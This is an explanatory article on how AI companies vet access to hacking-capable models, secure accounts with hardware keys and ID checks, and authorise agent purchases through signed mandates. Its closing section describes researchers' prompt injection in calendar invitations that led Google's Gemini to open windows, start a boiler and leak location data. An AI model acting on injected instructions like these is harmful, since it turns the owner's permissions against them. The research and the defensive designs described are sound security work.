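Someone who asks an AI model for help breaking into a computer may be testing their own defences or attacking somebody else's. Since February 2026, OpenAI has offered more help with such work to people it has vetted. Anthropic asks some users of its Claude models for an ID document and a selfie. OpenAI now also requires individuals in its programme to have a hardware security key, since an ID check at sign-up can't show who is using the account months later. Neither an ID check nor a key shows what the person plans to do, and OpenAI offers its strongest hacking model only to organisations it has approved.

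### Why the same request gets different answers

Attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. A company that has repaired a flaw in its software may want a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) to confirm that the repair holds, while a criminal wants the same code to break in. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from a careful developer or a thief. Refusing all such requests leaves defenders without help, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates.

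OpenAI refuses some users less often than others. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to build an exploit for a published flaw. GPT-5.5 refused an ordinary user and offered safer help, such as a tool to check for out-of-date software, but it wrote the exploit for a user with trusted access. When the trusted user asked to try the exploit on a live server, GPT-5.5 refused, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, went ahead.

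Screening software blocks some requests, and the model is trained to refuse others. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the screening and 2.0% without it, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, so almost all the difference came from retraining the model. The test left out routine defensive work, where removing the screening may help much more.

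The models have also become far more capable. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, 2026, turned 948 flaws in the Linux operating system into working exploits, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, classed as high severity. OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability as Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that OpenAI was starting with a small number of customers because the model could make attacks much more powerful if misused.

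### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on February 5, 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work. Researchers who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme. In August, OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general-purpose models, and Daybreak Red adds access to the specialised hacking models. The table gives examples from OpenAI's current published list.

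| | No special access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Code review, patching | Malware analysis, incident response | Advanced security testing, vulnerability research |
| GPT-6 Sol | Ordinary refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Ordinary refusals | Ordinary refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
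| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue. In August, OpenAI announced both tiers as open to approved individuals, but it now reserves Red for businesses, with a few exceptions. Passing the individual ID check therefore doesn't give someone access to the hacking models, which OpenAI grants by reviewing whole organisations. This limits the damage if the ID check approves the wrong person, but a good record on Blue would be weak evidence that the same check could safely control access to GPT-6 Cyber.

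Even approved users get ordinary refusals until they turn on Daybreak, which is off by default in the app for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This default makes it less likely that an agent doing routine work will use abilities its owner didn't mean to unlock. It doesn't stop an intruder, who can also turn Daybreak on.

### Applying as an individual

An applicant for Daybreak Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid ChatGPT plan. According to OpenAI's instructions, the applicant must turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter login setting, and register at least two sign-in methods, including a hardware key, before starting the identity check. After the check, the applicant chooses which key to use for Daybreak, and OpenAI decides whether to grant access.

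Persona, a company that verifies identities for other businesses, runs the identity check. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the check includes a government ID, "know-your-customer" checks like those banks run on new clients, and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Persona helps establish that a real person is behind the account, but OpenAI decides whether to grant access. OpenAI also considers the intended work and whether the applicant could strengthen other people's security.

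An applicant can therefore pass Persona's check and still be turned down, as one user describes in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The user's work account couldn't use Advanced Account Security, so OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal one. The new account passed Persona's check, but OpenAI then said that the user's identity "couldn't be verified" or the account was "ineligible". The applicant can't tell whether to retake a photograph or give up. Withholding the exact reason may stop fraudsters from learning how to pass, but telling applicants which of the two applies would reveal little to them.

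### The hardware key and the moved deadline

The identity check happens only once, so if a criminal steals the password a month later, the account still counts as verified. OpenAI protects against this by requiring the hardware key at later logins.

OpenAI introduced the requirement in stages. On April 30, it launched the login setting as an option for anyone (*Introducing Advanced Account Security*, 2026). The setting turns off passwords, along with account recovery by email or text message. OpenAI said the setting would become compulsory on June 1 for individuals using its most permissive security models, though they could still use passkeys stored in software. In August, the company announced that individuals would need a hardware key from September 1. Organisations have their own rules, and in the spring they could instead confirm that their staff logins resisted phishing, in which a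 fake website captures login details.

A hardware security key is a physical device that stores a passkey and prevents anyone from copying it. At login, the website sends a fresh random number and the device signs it. The signature works only for the real site's address, so a fake login page captures nothing useful. A passkey in a password manager gives the same protection against fake pages, but someone who takes over the password manager account can copy it.

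To show that a key is a hardware one, OpenAI requires it to provide signed information about its device model, called attestation, during registration. Attestation identifies the kind of device but not the person using it. According to OpenAI, the device model must also have a current certification and prevent its secret from being exported. Two TrustKey keys, the T110 and T120, don't qualify.

In August, OpenAI told individual users to have a key by September 1, but its current instructions give existing users until October 1. Neither version explains the extra month. Yubico (2026), which makes hardware keys, announced on September 1 that the requirement had taken effect that day. It may have been describing the rule for new applicants or following the original schedule.

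Users can lose Daybreak if they turn off Advanced Account Security or no longer have a qualifying key registered. To get it back, they have to fix the problem, pass the identity check again and reapply, and approval isn't guaranteed. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a forum user describes losing access in July because a paid plan had lapsed, then getting stuck when trying to verify again. The rule is hard on people who make innocent mistakes, but it improves security because an intruder who turned off the stricter login to make it easier to return could lose the reduced refusals.

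### Ways around the key

Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points out that a thief may steal a session instead of a key. After a login, the browser or program stores proof that the login succeeded, and anyone who copies that proof can use the account until the proof expires. Advanced Account Security shortens sessions and sends an email about each new login, which limits how long a thief can use the account.

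Agents make the problem harder to avoid. An agent couldn't search for flaws overnight if every request to a model needed a tap on a physical key, but if one tap covers many requests, a thief who gets in after the tap can make requests too. Forrester raises this problem for software that calls OpenAI's models automatically. OpenAI can reduce the risk with shorter sessions but can't remove it without keeping a person beside the machine.

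An attacker could also get in through account recovery. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* explains that users receive recovery keys, codes for getting back into an account after losing the other sign-in methods. Once somebody enters a valid key, the account stays locked for 48 hours. Like the one-hour delay on iPhones, this gives the owner a chance to notice, and it is long enough to cover a night's sleep or a long flight. Owners can replace the keys if they think someone has seen them. But an owner who loses every sign-in method and every key may lose the account permanently, because OpenAI's support staff can't restore it.

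The key also doesn't verify who is using it, so a colleague who borrows it, and knows its PIN if it has one, can log in as the verified person. OpenAI's published requirements don't include repeating the identity check at each login, so the link between the account and that person depends on who has the key.

### The August verification fault

In August 2026, OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its verification process and then removed some individual accounts' access to Daybreak Blue. It apologised, wrote that "this was our error", and asked the people affected to reapply under its current requirements. It did not promise to restore their access or explain the fault. The removals suggest that the process had approved some accounts without checking them properly, but OpenAI's notice isn't evidence that anyone had used a false identity.

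Users describe losing access to Daybreak in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum. One had used it for more than a month before it disappeared without warning. OpenAI's support staff blamed a technical issue and told the user to reapply, but the new check marked the account as ineligible. The staff then said they could not restore the earlier result or change the new one. At least two other users said they had lost access and could not get it back.

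A working check may also have refused some of these users, but OpenAI gave them no way to find out. Under its August instructions, applicants could not retry or appeal. The current version lets them try again if the system offers another attempt, but support staff still can't overrule the result or give details of the checks behind it. Manjang, the Uber Eats courier, had a similar complaint about being unable to challenge a face check. The Daybreak users lost less than he did because they kept their ordinary ChatGPT accounts, but a security researcher with a client waiting could still lose paid work.

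### Anthropic's check on Claude users

Anthropic also uses Persona for its check. Its *Identity verification on Claude* tells users to have a physical government photo ID and a phone with a camera ready, and warns that they may need to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots, student cards, temporary paper IDs and mobile driving licences. Requiring the original document makes sense because a photo of a photo can hide signs of editing. How well a live selfie keeps out fakes depends on the liveness test, and laboratory results for these tests differ greatly between products.

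The main difference from Daybreak is how the check begins. OpenAI's users apply for a named benefit, while Claude users may be asked for ID when they try to use "certain capabilities", during routine platform checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Anthropic doesn't name the capabilities or say what account behaviour would trigger a check. Keeping the triggers secret makes them harder to avoid. The case for keeping the capabilities secret is weaker, because people could better decide whether to hand over a passport if they knew what they would get for it.

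| | OpenAI, Daybreak Blue for individuals | Anthropic, Claude |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the check | The user applies | Anthropic asks |
| Company running it | Persona | Persona |
| Further attempts | None in August 2026, now only if offered | Several |
| After the last failure | Support staff can't change the result | Users can ask Anthropic to look at the case |
| Hardware key | Required | Not among the listed requirements |

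Even the best product in the US government's identity study wrongly rejected about one person in ten, so allowing several attempts is important, although extra attempts also help impostors. Anthropic's approach is better for honest users with bad cameras. OpenAI's August rule was safer against fakes, but it would have needlessly shut out many more people unless somebody could review wrongful rejections.

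Anthropic says it may ban users even after they verify their identity, for reasons such as repeated violations of its usage policy, and it offers an appeal form. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* also lists being underage and creating an account from an unsupported location. An ID can provide evidence of a user's age, so someone who submits one to unlock a feature may lose the whole account.

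Persona collects and holds the ID images and selfies. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but says it doesn't copy them to its own systems, train models on them or share them for marketing. Anthropic sets the rules for how Persona uses the images and how long it keeps them. A break-in at Anthropic alone wouldn't necessarily expose the images. But Persona also checks people for OpenAI, so a break-in at Persona could affect customers of both companies, who can't replace their faces afterwards. Deleting the images right after each check would reduce that risk, but would leave no images to review in an appeal.

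### Real names and bad intentions

A criminal can have a valid passport. Suppose that 10,000 people apply for access and 100 of them plan to misuse it, 60 with their own documents and 40 with false ones. The check accepts 90% of people with genuine documents and 10% of those with false ones. It then approves 58 of the 100:

60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.1 = 58

A check that caught every false document would still approve 54 people planning misuse. The original check also wrongly refuses 990 of the 9,900 honest applicants. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever most people planning misuse are willing to apply under their own names.

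Applicants who use their own names expose themselves to consequences. Forrester expects Anthropic's check to deter some attackers and to make it easier to connect one person's activity across accounts. If a company bans someone after an identity check, that person can't return with just a new email address, because the next check would also require a document. The check may therefore reduce the number of applicants planning misuse, but it gives those who still apply more reason to use false documents.

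Any other evidence of the user's purpose has to come from the work itself. In OpenAI's example with the live server, the published request includes the server's address but no proof that the user has permission to attack it. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that users own or have permission to test, requires users to agree to its rules, and monitors what they do. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the limits that a researcher sets. That training should help when an agent would otherwise stray onto someone else's network, but not when the researcher lies about what they have permission to test.

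For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI adds an internet address allowlist, so programs can send requests to the model only from addresses OpenAI has approved for that customer. An internet address is weak evidence of what country someone is in, but it is better evidence that a request came through the customer's own network. A stolen credential isn't enough by itself, because an ordinary VPN would give the thief a different address. The list can't stop a dishonest employee or an intruder who already controls a computer on that network.

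OpenAI also forbids customers from reselling Daybreak access or building it into products for outsiders. Consultancies such as Accenture and IBM can use the models on a client's behalf, but OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that access stays with the consultancy. A hardware key helps enforce the ban because an account holder can't send copies of it to buyers, but it can't stop a holder who is willing to make requests for somebody else. The Vietnamese gambling ring relied on similar cooperation from the account holders it paid. Monitoring is more likely to stop this, though a security consultant who tests many companies' systems might look much like someone selling access to strangers.

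### Which defenders get in

The case for giving vetted defenders more capable models rests on the results so far. GPT-5.6-Cyber found two unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, which together could let an attacker break out of one of its protective barriers. OpenAI reported them to Google, which fixed them. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps said the model had taken less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional effort. A blanket refusal would have prevented this work, while unrestricted release would have given attackers the same abilities.

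The advantage is temporary. When OpenAI launched the programme in February, it predicted that many models with strong hacking skills would soon be widely available, including some that people could download and run themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) calls the present a "defender's window". If that is right, who gets access in the first months matters a great deal.

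O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that large companies get a head start while independent maintainers of the open-source software those companies depend on have to deal with flaws found by other people's tools. OpenAI has offered selected maintainers credits and a tool that finds and fixes flaws. Any adult in a supported region with a paid plan and a key can also apply for Blue. O'Shei's objection is therefore strongest for GPT-6 Cyber, which a volunteer working alone can't apply for.

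Other people are excluded for reasons unrelated to their trustworthiness. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* reports that OpenAI is tightening restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions. Forrester notes that hardware keys may be hard to buy in some countries and hard for people with limited vision or dexterity to use. Software can also fail on unfamiliar documents. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a thread about a separate OpenAI identity check, a user blames a language mismatch in how an ID was read, and OpenAI's support staff confirm that there is no second attempt.

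Forrester suggests replacing hardware keys with software passkeys that a password manager can synchronise, along with continued checks on how the account is used. That would cost less and help people who can't get a key. But synchronising a passkey copies it to other devices, and the main protection a hardware key adds is preventing such copies. The suggestion might suit Blue, where the models have narrower abilities. For people who can't use a particular key because of a disability, OpenAI could instead approve more types of hardware.

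Privacy objections are stronger against Anthropic's check than against OpenAI's. Daybreak applicants ask for reduced refusals and know in advance that they will have to show ID, whereas Claude users may be asked for it during a routine check on the platform. Forrester expects some users to move to companies that don't ask for ID, or to run their own models. People who plan to misuse a model have the most reason to leave, so an ID check on ordinary uses could collect many honest people's documents and miss the people it was meant to catch.

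## Fingerprint and face approval of purchases by agents

An ID check at sign-up gives no evidence that the account holder wants an agent to buy a particular thing. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent are meant to supply that evidence with a mandate, a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or do. A face or fingerprint check on the user's phone can release the key that signs the mandate. The signature is strong evidence of which terms the key signed, but much weaker evidence that the user read them. In AP2's newer mode, one check can cover purchases that the agent makes days later.

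### How a face releases a key

During set-up, the phone creates a pair of matching keys. The private key stays in a protected chip, and the phone registers the public key with a bank or card company. When an agent wants approval, the phone displays the terms, and if the owner passes the face check, the chip uses the private key to sign the mandate. In symbols:

h = H(m)

σ = Sign(k, h)

Verify(K, h, σ) = valid or invalid

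Here m is the mandate, k is the private key and K is the public key. H is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the text. If somebody changes $150 to $1,500 after the owner has signed, the hash h changes and the signature σ fails verification.

The merchant's software verifies the key, not the face, so a false match or a dishonest set-up still produces a valid signature. A passkey's signature can include a flag showing that the device verified its user, but entering a PIN sets the same flag as a face match.

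The FIDO Alliance says Verifiable Intent requires a biometric step before an agent can complete a purchase. But the technical summary in Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) requires only a signature from the key on the user's device. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists biometrics as one example of how a user might authenticate. AP2's mandates have no dedicated field for a biometric result, though an optional field for risk data could hold one.

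### Buying a $150 rabbit

AP2's documentation includes a sample request to buy an adult Holland Lop rabbit for $150, with the buyer present. The agent adds the rabbit to a cart, and the merchant signs the cart to commit to the item and price. The agent then drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the buyer is purchasing and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the payee, the amount and the card, and goes to the payment companies.

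The owner approves both on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, such as a phone's operating system, a banking app or an ordinary, non-AI part of the agent's own app. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids using an AI model to run this surface. Its designers assume nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every AI model as a potential attacker, including the user's own shopping agent. The ban is sensible because a signature gives little protection if the agent controls what the owner reads before signing. In the rabbit example, the agent sends the text to be displayed separately from the mandates, so the trusted surface also has to make sure that text matches the mandates.

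After the face check, the phone signs the mandates and returns them to the agent. The agent sends the payment mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which verifies it and issues a token that works only for this purchase. The merchant receives the token and the checkout mandate, confirms that the mandate matches its cart, and starts the payment. Its payment processor then checks that the token belongs to the same cart. The merchant and the processor each issue a signed receipt.

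| Information | Where it is signed | Merchant sees it | Payment companies see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Checkout mandate | Yes | No, only a hash of the cart |
| Payee and total | Payment mandate | Yes, from its own cart | Yes |
| Card or other payment method | Payment mandate | A token, perhaps with the last four digits | Yes |
| Spending cap, if the owner set one | Payment mandate | No | Yes |
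| Face or fingerprint | Nowhere | No | No |

The two mandates contain the same hash of the merchant's signed cart:

checkout hash = transaction ID = H(signed cart)

A thief who stole a payment mandate for a rabbit couldn't use it to pay for a television, because a cart containing a television would have a different hash.

### What selective disclosure hides

Both systems use selective disclosure, which lets an agent reveal part of a signed record. The signed record contains a hash of each hidden item instead of the item itself:

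digest = H(random salt, item)

Suppose the owner allows purchases from either of two shops. The agent gives the first shop that shop's name and salt, and the shop calculates the digest from them and finds it in the signed record. The first shop can't read the second shop's name, and the random salt stops it from finding that name by trial and error.

Hiding the spending cap from the merchant is particularly useful because a shop that knew an agent could spend $200 might raise a $160 price to $199. The protection fails if the agent mentions the cap while negotiating.

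When an agent buys on its own using Verifiable Intent, it sees the full record of the purchase, because it builds both the part for the merchant and the part for the payment network. The FIDO Alliance states that no single participant sees the full record, which may be true of merchants and banks but not of the agent. In AP2, the shopping agent likewise drafts both mandates and can produce both in a dispute. AP2 also lets one company play several roles, so a merchant that processes its own payments could see both parts. The company that runs the agent may learn everything a household buys, even with selective disclosure, which Mastercard presents as a way to share only the minimum necessary information.

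### The chain of keys in Verifiable Intent

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and designed it to work with AP2. Verifiable Intent has up to three layers, and each layer specifies the key that must sign the next.

| Layer | Who signs | Main contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | User's email address, last four card digits and public key | About a year |
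| 2, user present | User's device | Final cart and payment | About 15 minutes |
| 2, agent acting alone | User's device | Limits and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, agent acting alone | Agent | Final cart for the merchant, final payment for the network | About 5 minutes |

Two layers would be enough to buy the rabbit. The card company vouches for the phone's key, and the phone signs the cart and the payment. If the owner had instead asked the agent to find any suitable rabbit under $200, the agent would add the third layer after choosing a rabbit.

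Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's technology chief, says the AP2 layer defines what a user has consented to and the Verifiable Intent layer proves it. But the two overlap, since both define signed mandates, spending limits and separate modes for when the user is present or absent.

Soffio (2026), in *FIDO's Agentic Commerce Blueprint Is a Major Step Forward*, argues that neither system settles how to verify the real identity behind an agent. Soffio works for Prove, which sells identity checks, but Mastercard's summary supports the point, because it leaves the credential provider's enrolment process outside the specification. If a criminal registered their phone with someone else's card, every later signature would be valid and the chain of keys would lead back to that phone.

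In Verifiable Intent, software verifies the amount, payee and merchant, but product name, brand, colour and size serve only as background information. A network could therefore block a $400 pair of shoes if the limit is $300, but might let through a pair in the wrong size. AP2 can be stricter because its mandates can list acceptable products by catalogue number.

### Approval before the agent has found anything

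The original roadmap for AP2 listed support for purchases with the user present. Version 0.2 also covers "Human Not Present" purchases, such as buying a pair of shoes once the price falls below $100. The agent repeats the request back to the user, who approves a set of limits with a face check or similar method. This creates an "open" mandate containing the limits and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a purchase within the limits, it signs a "closed" mandate with its own key and sends both mandates. The merchant and the payment companies then check that the purchase is within the limits.

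The same documentation gives the example of an agent buying gold sneakers. The mandate lets the agent buy one named product from one named shop for up to $200, and it expires an hour after its creation. The agent buys the sneakers for $199. The owner would have authorised these limits with a face check, but nobody looks at the final cart before the agent pays.

In that example, the company that provides the agent signs the open mandate, and the user's key doesn't sign anything. AP2 allows this if merchants trust the company to have asked the user first. This is simpler because users don't need a credential from a bank. But a face check on the phone then only prompts a remote server to sign, and someone who gained control of the company's key could approve purchases for all its customers. AP2 requires the company to keep the key away from the agent. A signature from the user's phone would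 be better evidence, because someone who broke into the company couldn't forge it.

Some requests are hard to turn into limits. AP2's documentation gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The protocol can enforce the price limit, but not "close to the main stage", unless the agent lists acceptable tickets in advance. If a merchant isn't sure it can meet the request, it can ask for the user to come back and confirm.

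### A $500 budget that ends on June 30

In a hypothetical example, a homeowner uses a single face check to let an agent buy paint from one shop whenever the builder needs more. The mandate allows up to $200 per purchase and $500 in total, and expires at the end of June 30. The agent attempts six purchases.

| Date | Purchase | Result | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 3 | $180 | Allowed | $180 |
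| June 10 | $210 | Refused, over $200 | $180 |
| June 14 | $190 | Allowed | $370 |
| June 20 | $150 | Refused, total would be $520 | $370 |
| June 24 | $100 at another shop | Refused, wrong shop | $370 |
| July 1 | $50 | Refused, mandate has expired | $370 |

The limits stop four purchases without asking the owner anything. They can't tell whether the two allowed purchases were good ones, and the $190 might have bought the wrong colour. For n purchases with a cap of m each and a total budget of B, the most the owner can lose is:

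maximum loss = the smaller of n × m and B

AP2 makes both the budget and the limit on the number of purchases optional. Without either, an agent with permission to buy on demand could keep spending $200 at a time until the mandate expired. The expiry time is also optional, though AP2 recommends the shortest one that lets the agent finish the task.

A budget also needs a reliable running total. AP2 requires whoever evaluates the limit to add up earlier purchases, but if two payment companies each counted only the purchases they handled, the agent could spend up to $500 through each. AP2 is also unclear about units. It defines the cap on a single purchase in cents but gives "100.50" as an example, and its budget example is "1000.00" with no stated unit. If a developer entered 50000, meaning cents, and the payment company read it as dollars, the $500 budget would become $50,000.

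A mandate meant for one purchase has a similar weakness. AP2 requires the ordinary software around the agent not to sign a second purchase until it has a receipt rejecting the first. Payment companies may refuse overlapping purchases but don't have to. If both defences failed, the sneaker mandate could be used to buy two pairs, and the owner would pay $398 despite a $200 cap.

Cancelling a mandate is less reliable than letting it expire. The World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), an article by FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, calls for users to be able to withdraw an agent's authority at any time. AP2 recommends that shopping agents give users a way to manage active mandates, but its steps for merchants don't mention checking whether the user has cancelled one. Unless companies add that step, cancellation works only if the agent's software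 stops using the mandate. A short expiry is therefore safer. Verifiable Intent's minimum of 24 hours for an agent acting alone is long for a ten-minute task.

### The FIDO Alliance's two working groups

On April 28, 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that two groups would work on standards for agents. One of them, the new Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group, deals with how people delegate actions to agents, including how an agent can sign in for its user without holding the user's password. Its chairs came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and its vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta.

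The Payments Technical Working Group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is developing specifications for purchases. Google contributed AP2 and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent as starting points. The specifications could decide what counts as proof when a customer disputes a charge. But all the chairs that FIDO named come from companies, two of which run card networks. Neither AP2 nor Verifiable Intent sets rules for resolving disputes. AP2's documentation describes its records as "non-repudiable", meaning the signer can't plausibly deny them, but a customer can admit to signing and still truthfully say that someone deceived them.

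FIDO's members emphasise different stages of an agent's purchase. In the announcement, Soffio argued that trust can't rest on "one-time checks at delegation" and has to be maintained through each of the agent's actions. Haider Iqbal of Thales, a security company, called trust at delegation "critical". Both can be right, since a later check can only compare a purchase with the terms the user originally approved.

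FIDO does not appear to have published a finished specification from either group. On September 18, Shikiar described the main tasks as still to be done. EMVCo, the card industry's technical body, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the companies involved in a card payment see information about what the consumer had authorised. A merchant that adopts AP2 now may therefore have to change its software when the final standards come out.

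### Fingerprint devices, keys made from faces, and proof of a human

Other companies give the sensor a larger role. *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) reports that the security company Token has introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents. A separate fingerprint device without a passcode fallback would keep out a thief who had watched the owner type the phone's passcode.

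A separate approval device protects the owner only if the screen showing the request can be trusted. If the owner reads "$150, rabbit" on an infected laptop and touches a device with no display, the device may sign a different request. A small screen on the device showing the payee and amount could protect purchases more than a better fingerprint sensor would.

ZeroBiometrics takes a different approach and derives the key from the face itself. This is difficult because two pictures of a face never produce identical data, while a key that is wrong by one bit is useless. One textbook solution uses an error-correcting code. The system combines the face data with a coded version of the key and stores only the result, called helper data. In a toy example, the face gives the bits 10110 and the key is a single 1, coded as 11111. The symbol ⊕ compares two strings and gives 1 wherever they differ:

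helper data = 10110 ⊕ 11111 = 01001

Later, the camera reads the same face slightly differently, as 10010:

10010 ⊕ 01001 = 11011

Most of the bits are 1, so the system recovers the correct key. Real systems use much longer strings, and ZeroBiometrics may use another method, but every such design has to tolerate some differences between pictures.

If a private key is derived from the owner's face, the system doesn't have to store the key or an ordinary face template, and an owner who loses a phone may be able to recreate the key on a new one. But the system has to tolerate small differences between scans of the owner's face, so anyone whose face data is close enough can also recreate the key. If strangers match once in 10,000 comparisons, the key is about as hard to guess as a four-digit PIN, however long the key is, and is safe only if something limits the number of tries. A random key inside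 a phone's chip doesn't have this weakness, because a picture of the owner doesn't help an attacker guess it. A face-derived key therefore needs a liveness test and preferably a registered device, which makes it less convenient.

World, the identity project that Sam Altman co-founded, enrols people with iris scans and offers a "proof of human" for their agents. The proof is meant to let a website confirm that a real person is behind an agent without learning the person's name. That could help a concert promoter who wants to stop one person from sending 1,000 agents to buy tickets. It is much weaker evidence about a particular purchase, because it doesn't show whether the owner of a rabbit-buying agent wanted one rabbit or ten. People could also lend or sell their proof, as the paid account holders in Vietnam did with their bank accounts.

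Accurate sensors would improve all these designs, but the three companies' claims need different tests. A buyer would want Token's attack acceptance rate, the rate at which ZeroBiometrics' system gives strangers the right key, and evidence of how often people pass World's proof to someone else.

### Asking about every purchase, or only some

The case for approving each purchase rests on Gervais's point that approval has to concern a specific action. European payment rules contain a similar idea called dynamic linking, in which the code that approves a payment works only for the amount and payee the customer was shown. AP2's glossary mentions dynamic linking as a purpose of strong customer authentication, the checks those rules require. A signature on the rabbit's final cart fits this idea well, but a mandate to spend up to $200 fits less well because the final amount isn't known yet. Mastercard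 does not claim that Verifiable Intent complies with the European rules.

ChatGPT Wallet's check on every purchase is a small burden for someone who buys a few things a week through an agent, but it would be a much larger one for a household whose agent reorders food, medicine and cleaning supplies every day.

The objection to asking about every purchase is the consent fatigue that NIST warned about. If people approve by reflex, the system collects a signature for every purchase but very little real consent. Suppose an agent makes 300 purchases a month, and the owner would refuse one of them if they read the request. The table gives the average loss from that purchase in three hypothetical situations.

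| When the phone asks | Share of prompts the owner reads | Loss if the bad purchase is $900 | Loss if it is $190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every purchase | 20% | $720 | $152 |
| Only purchases over $200 | 90% | $90 | $190 |
| Every purchase | 90% | $90 | $19 |

If frequent prompts reduce the share people read from 90% to 20%, asking only about large purchases cuts the average loss from a $900 mistake by seven eighths and slightly increases the loss from a $190 mistake. If people kept reading 90% of prompts however many they saw, asking every time would never be worse. The disagreement over when to ask therefore depends on how quickly people's attention falls, which researchers can measure.

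Studies of computer security warnings have repeatedly found that people pay less attention to a message after seeing it many times. They may pay more attention to purchase prompts because their own money is involved, or less because nearly all the requests will be for purchases they wanted. AP2's documentation doesn't include a user test of its approval screen. A useful test would ask volunteers to approve or reject an agent's purchases for several weeks, occasionally insert a wrong payee or amount, and count how many of these errors they noticed. Comparing people who got one prompt a day with people who got 20 would show how much extra prompts reduce the share of errors people notice.

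Until there are such results, a mixed system seems the best choice for most households. The owner would set a small budget with a short expiry for routine purchases, and the phone would require a face check on the final cart for anything larger or from a new shop. PayPal already adds checks when a payment looks risky, and suggests that these adaptive step-ups could help verify consent under AP2. AP2 also lets a merchant or credential provider that can't confirm a purchase is within the mandate send it back for the owner's approval. In the paint example, the phone could prompt the owner to review the $210 order on June 10 instead of refusing it. One extra prompt in a month is rare enough that the owner might read it.

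## Agents misdirected after a genuine check

Even after a face check correctly identifies the owner, an agent can carry out a stranger's instructions. In 2025, researchers sent calendar invitations that led Google's Gemini assistant to open a window and start a boiler, using the owner's own permissions. Microsoft's Recall, which keeps a searchable history of what was on a person's screen, has a related weakness. After the right person unlocks it, other software on the computer can read the history too. Checks that run outside the AI model can limit the damage, but in the most detailed test of such checks, they let through most of the harmful actions that the agent had permission to take.

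### Calendar invitations that reached home devices

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. The attacker needed the victim's email address and a way to share an item containing a prompt injection, such as an invitation, email or document. Gemini read the injection when the victim asked an ordinary question about their meetings or messages.

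Gemini then opened the window, turned on the boiler and switched on the lights in a researcher's home. In other trials it deleted a calendar event, started a Zoom call that showed the user on video, and leaked the phone's approximate location, meeting titles and an email's subject line. Google had designed Gemini so that its calendar component couldn't start its home component directly. But a central model plans each step using the components' output, so text from the invitation could still influence what happened in the house.

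The researchers didn't test a face or voice check, so their results don't show that this attack defeats one. But they show why a check at the start of the session wouldn't have helped. The person asking was the owner, who had permission to open the window, so even a perfect sensor would have accepted them. A check just before the window opened could have helped if the screen had shown that the check was for opening the window, because someone who had asked about meetings would probably have noticed.

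Nassi and colleagues score how easy each attack would be on six factors, from 0 (hard) to 3 (easy), and average the scores. The study doesn't give success rates. The table gives their scores for a typical attack, before and after a set of defences they propose.

| Factor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | 2 | 1 |
| Opportunity | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 2 | 0 |
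| Preparation time | 3 | 0 |
| What the user has to do | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.17 |

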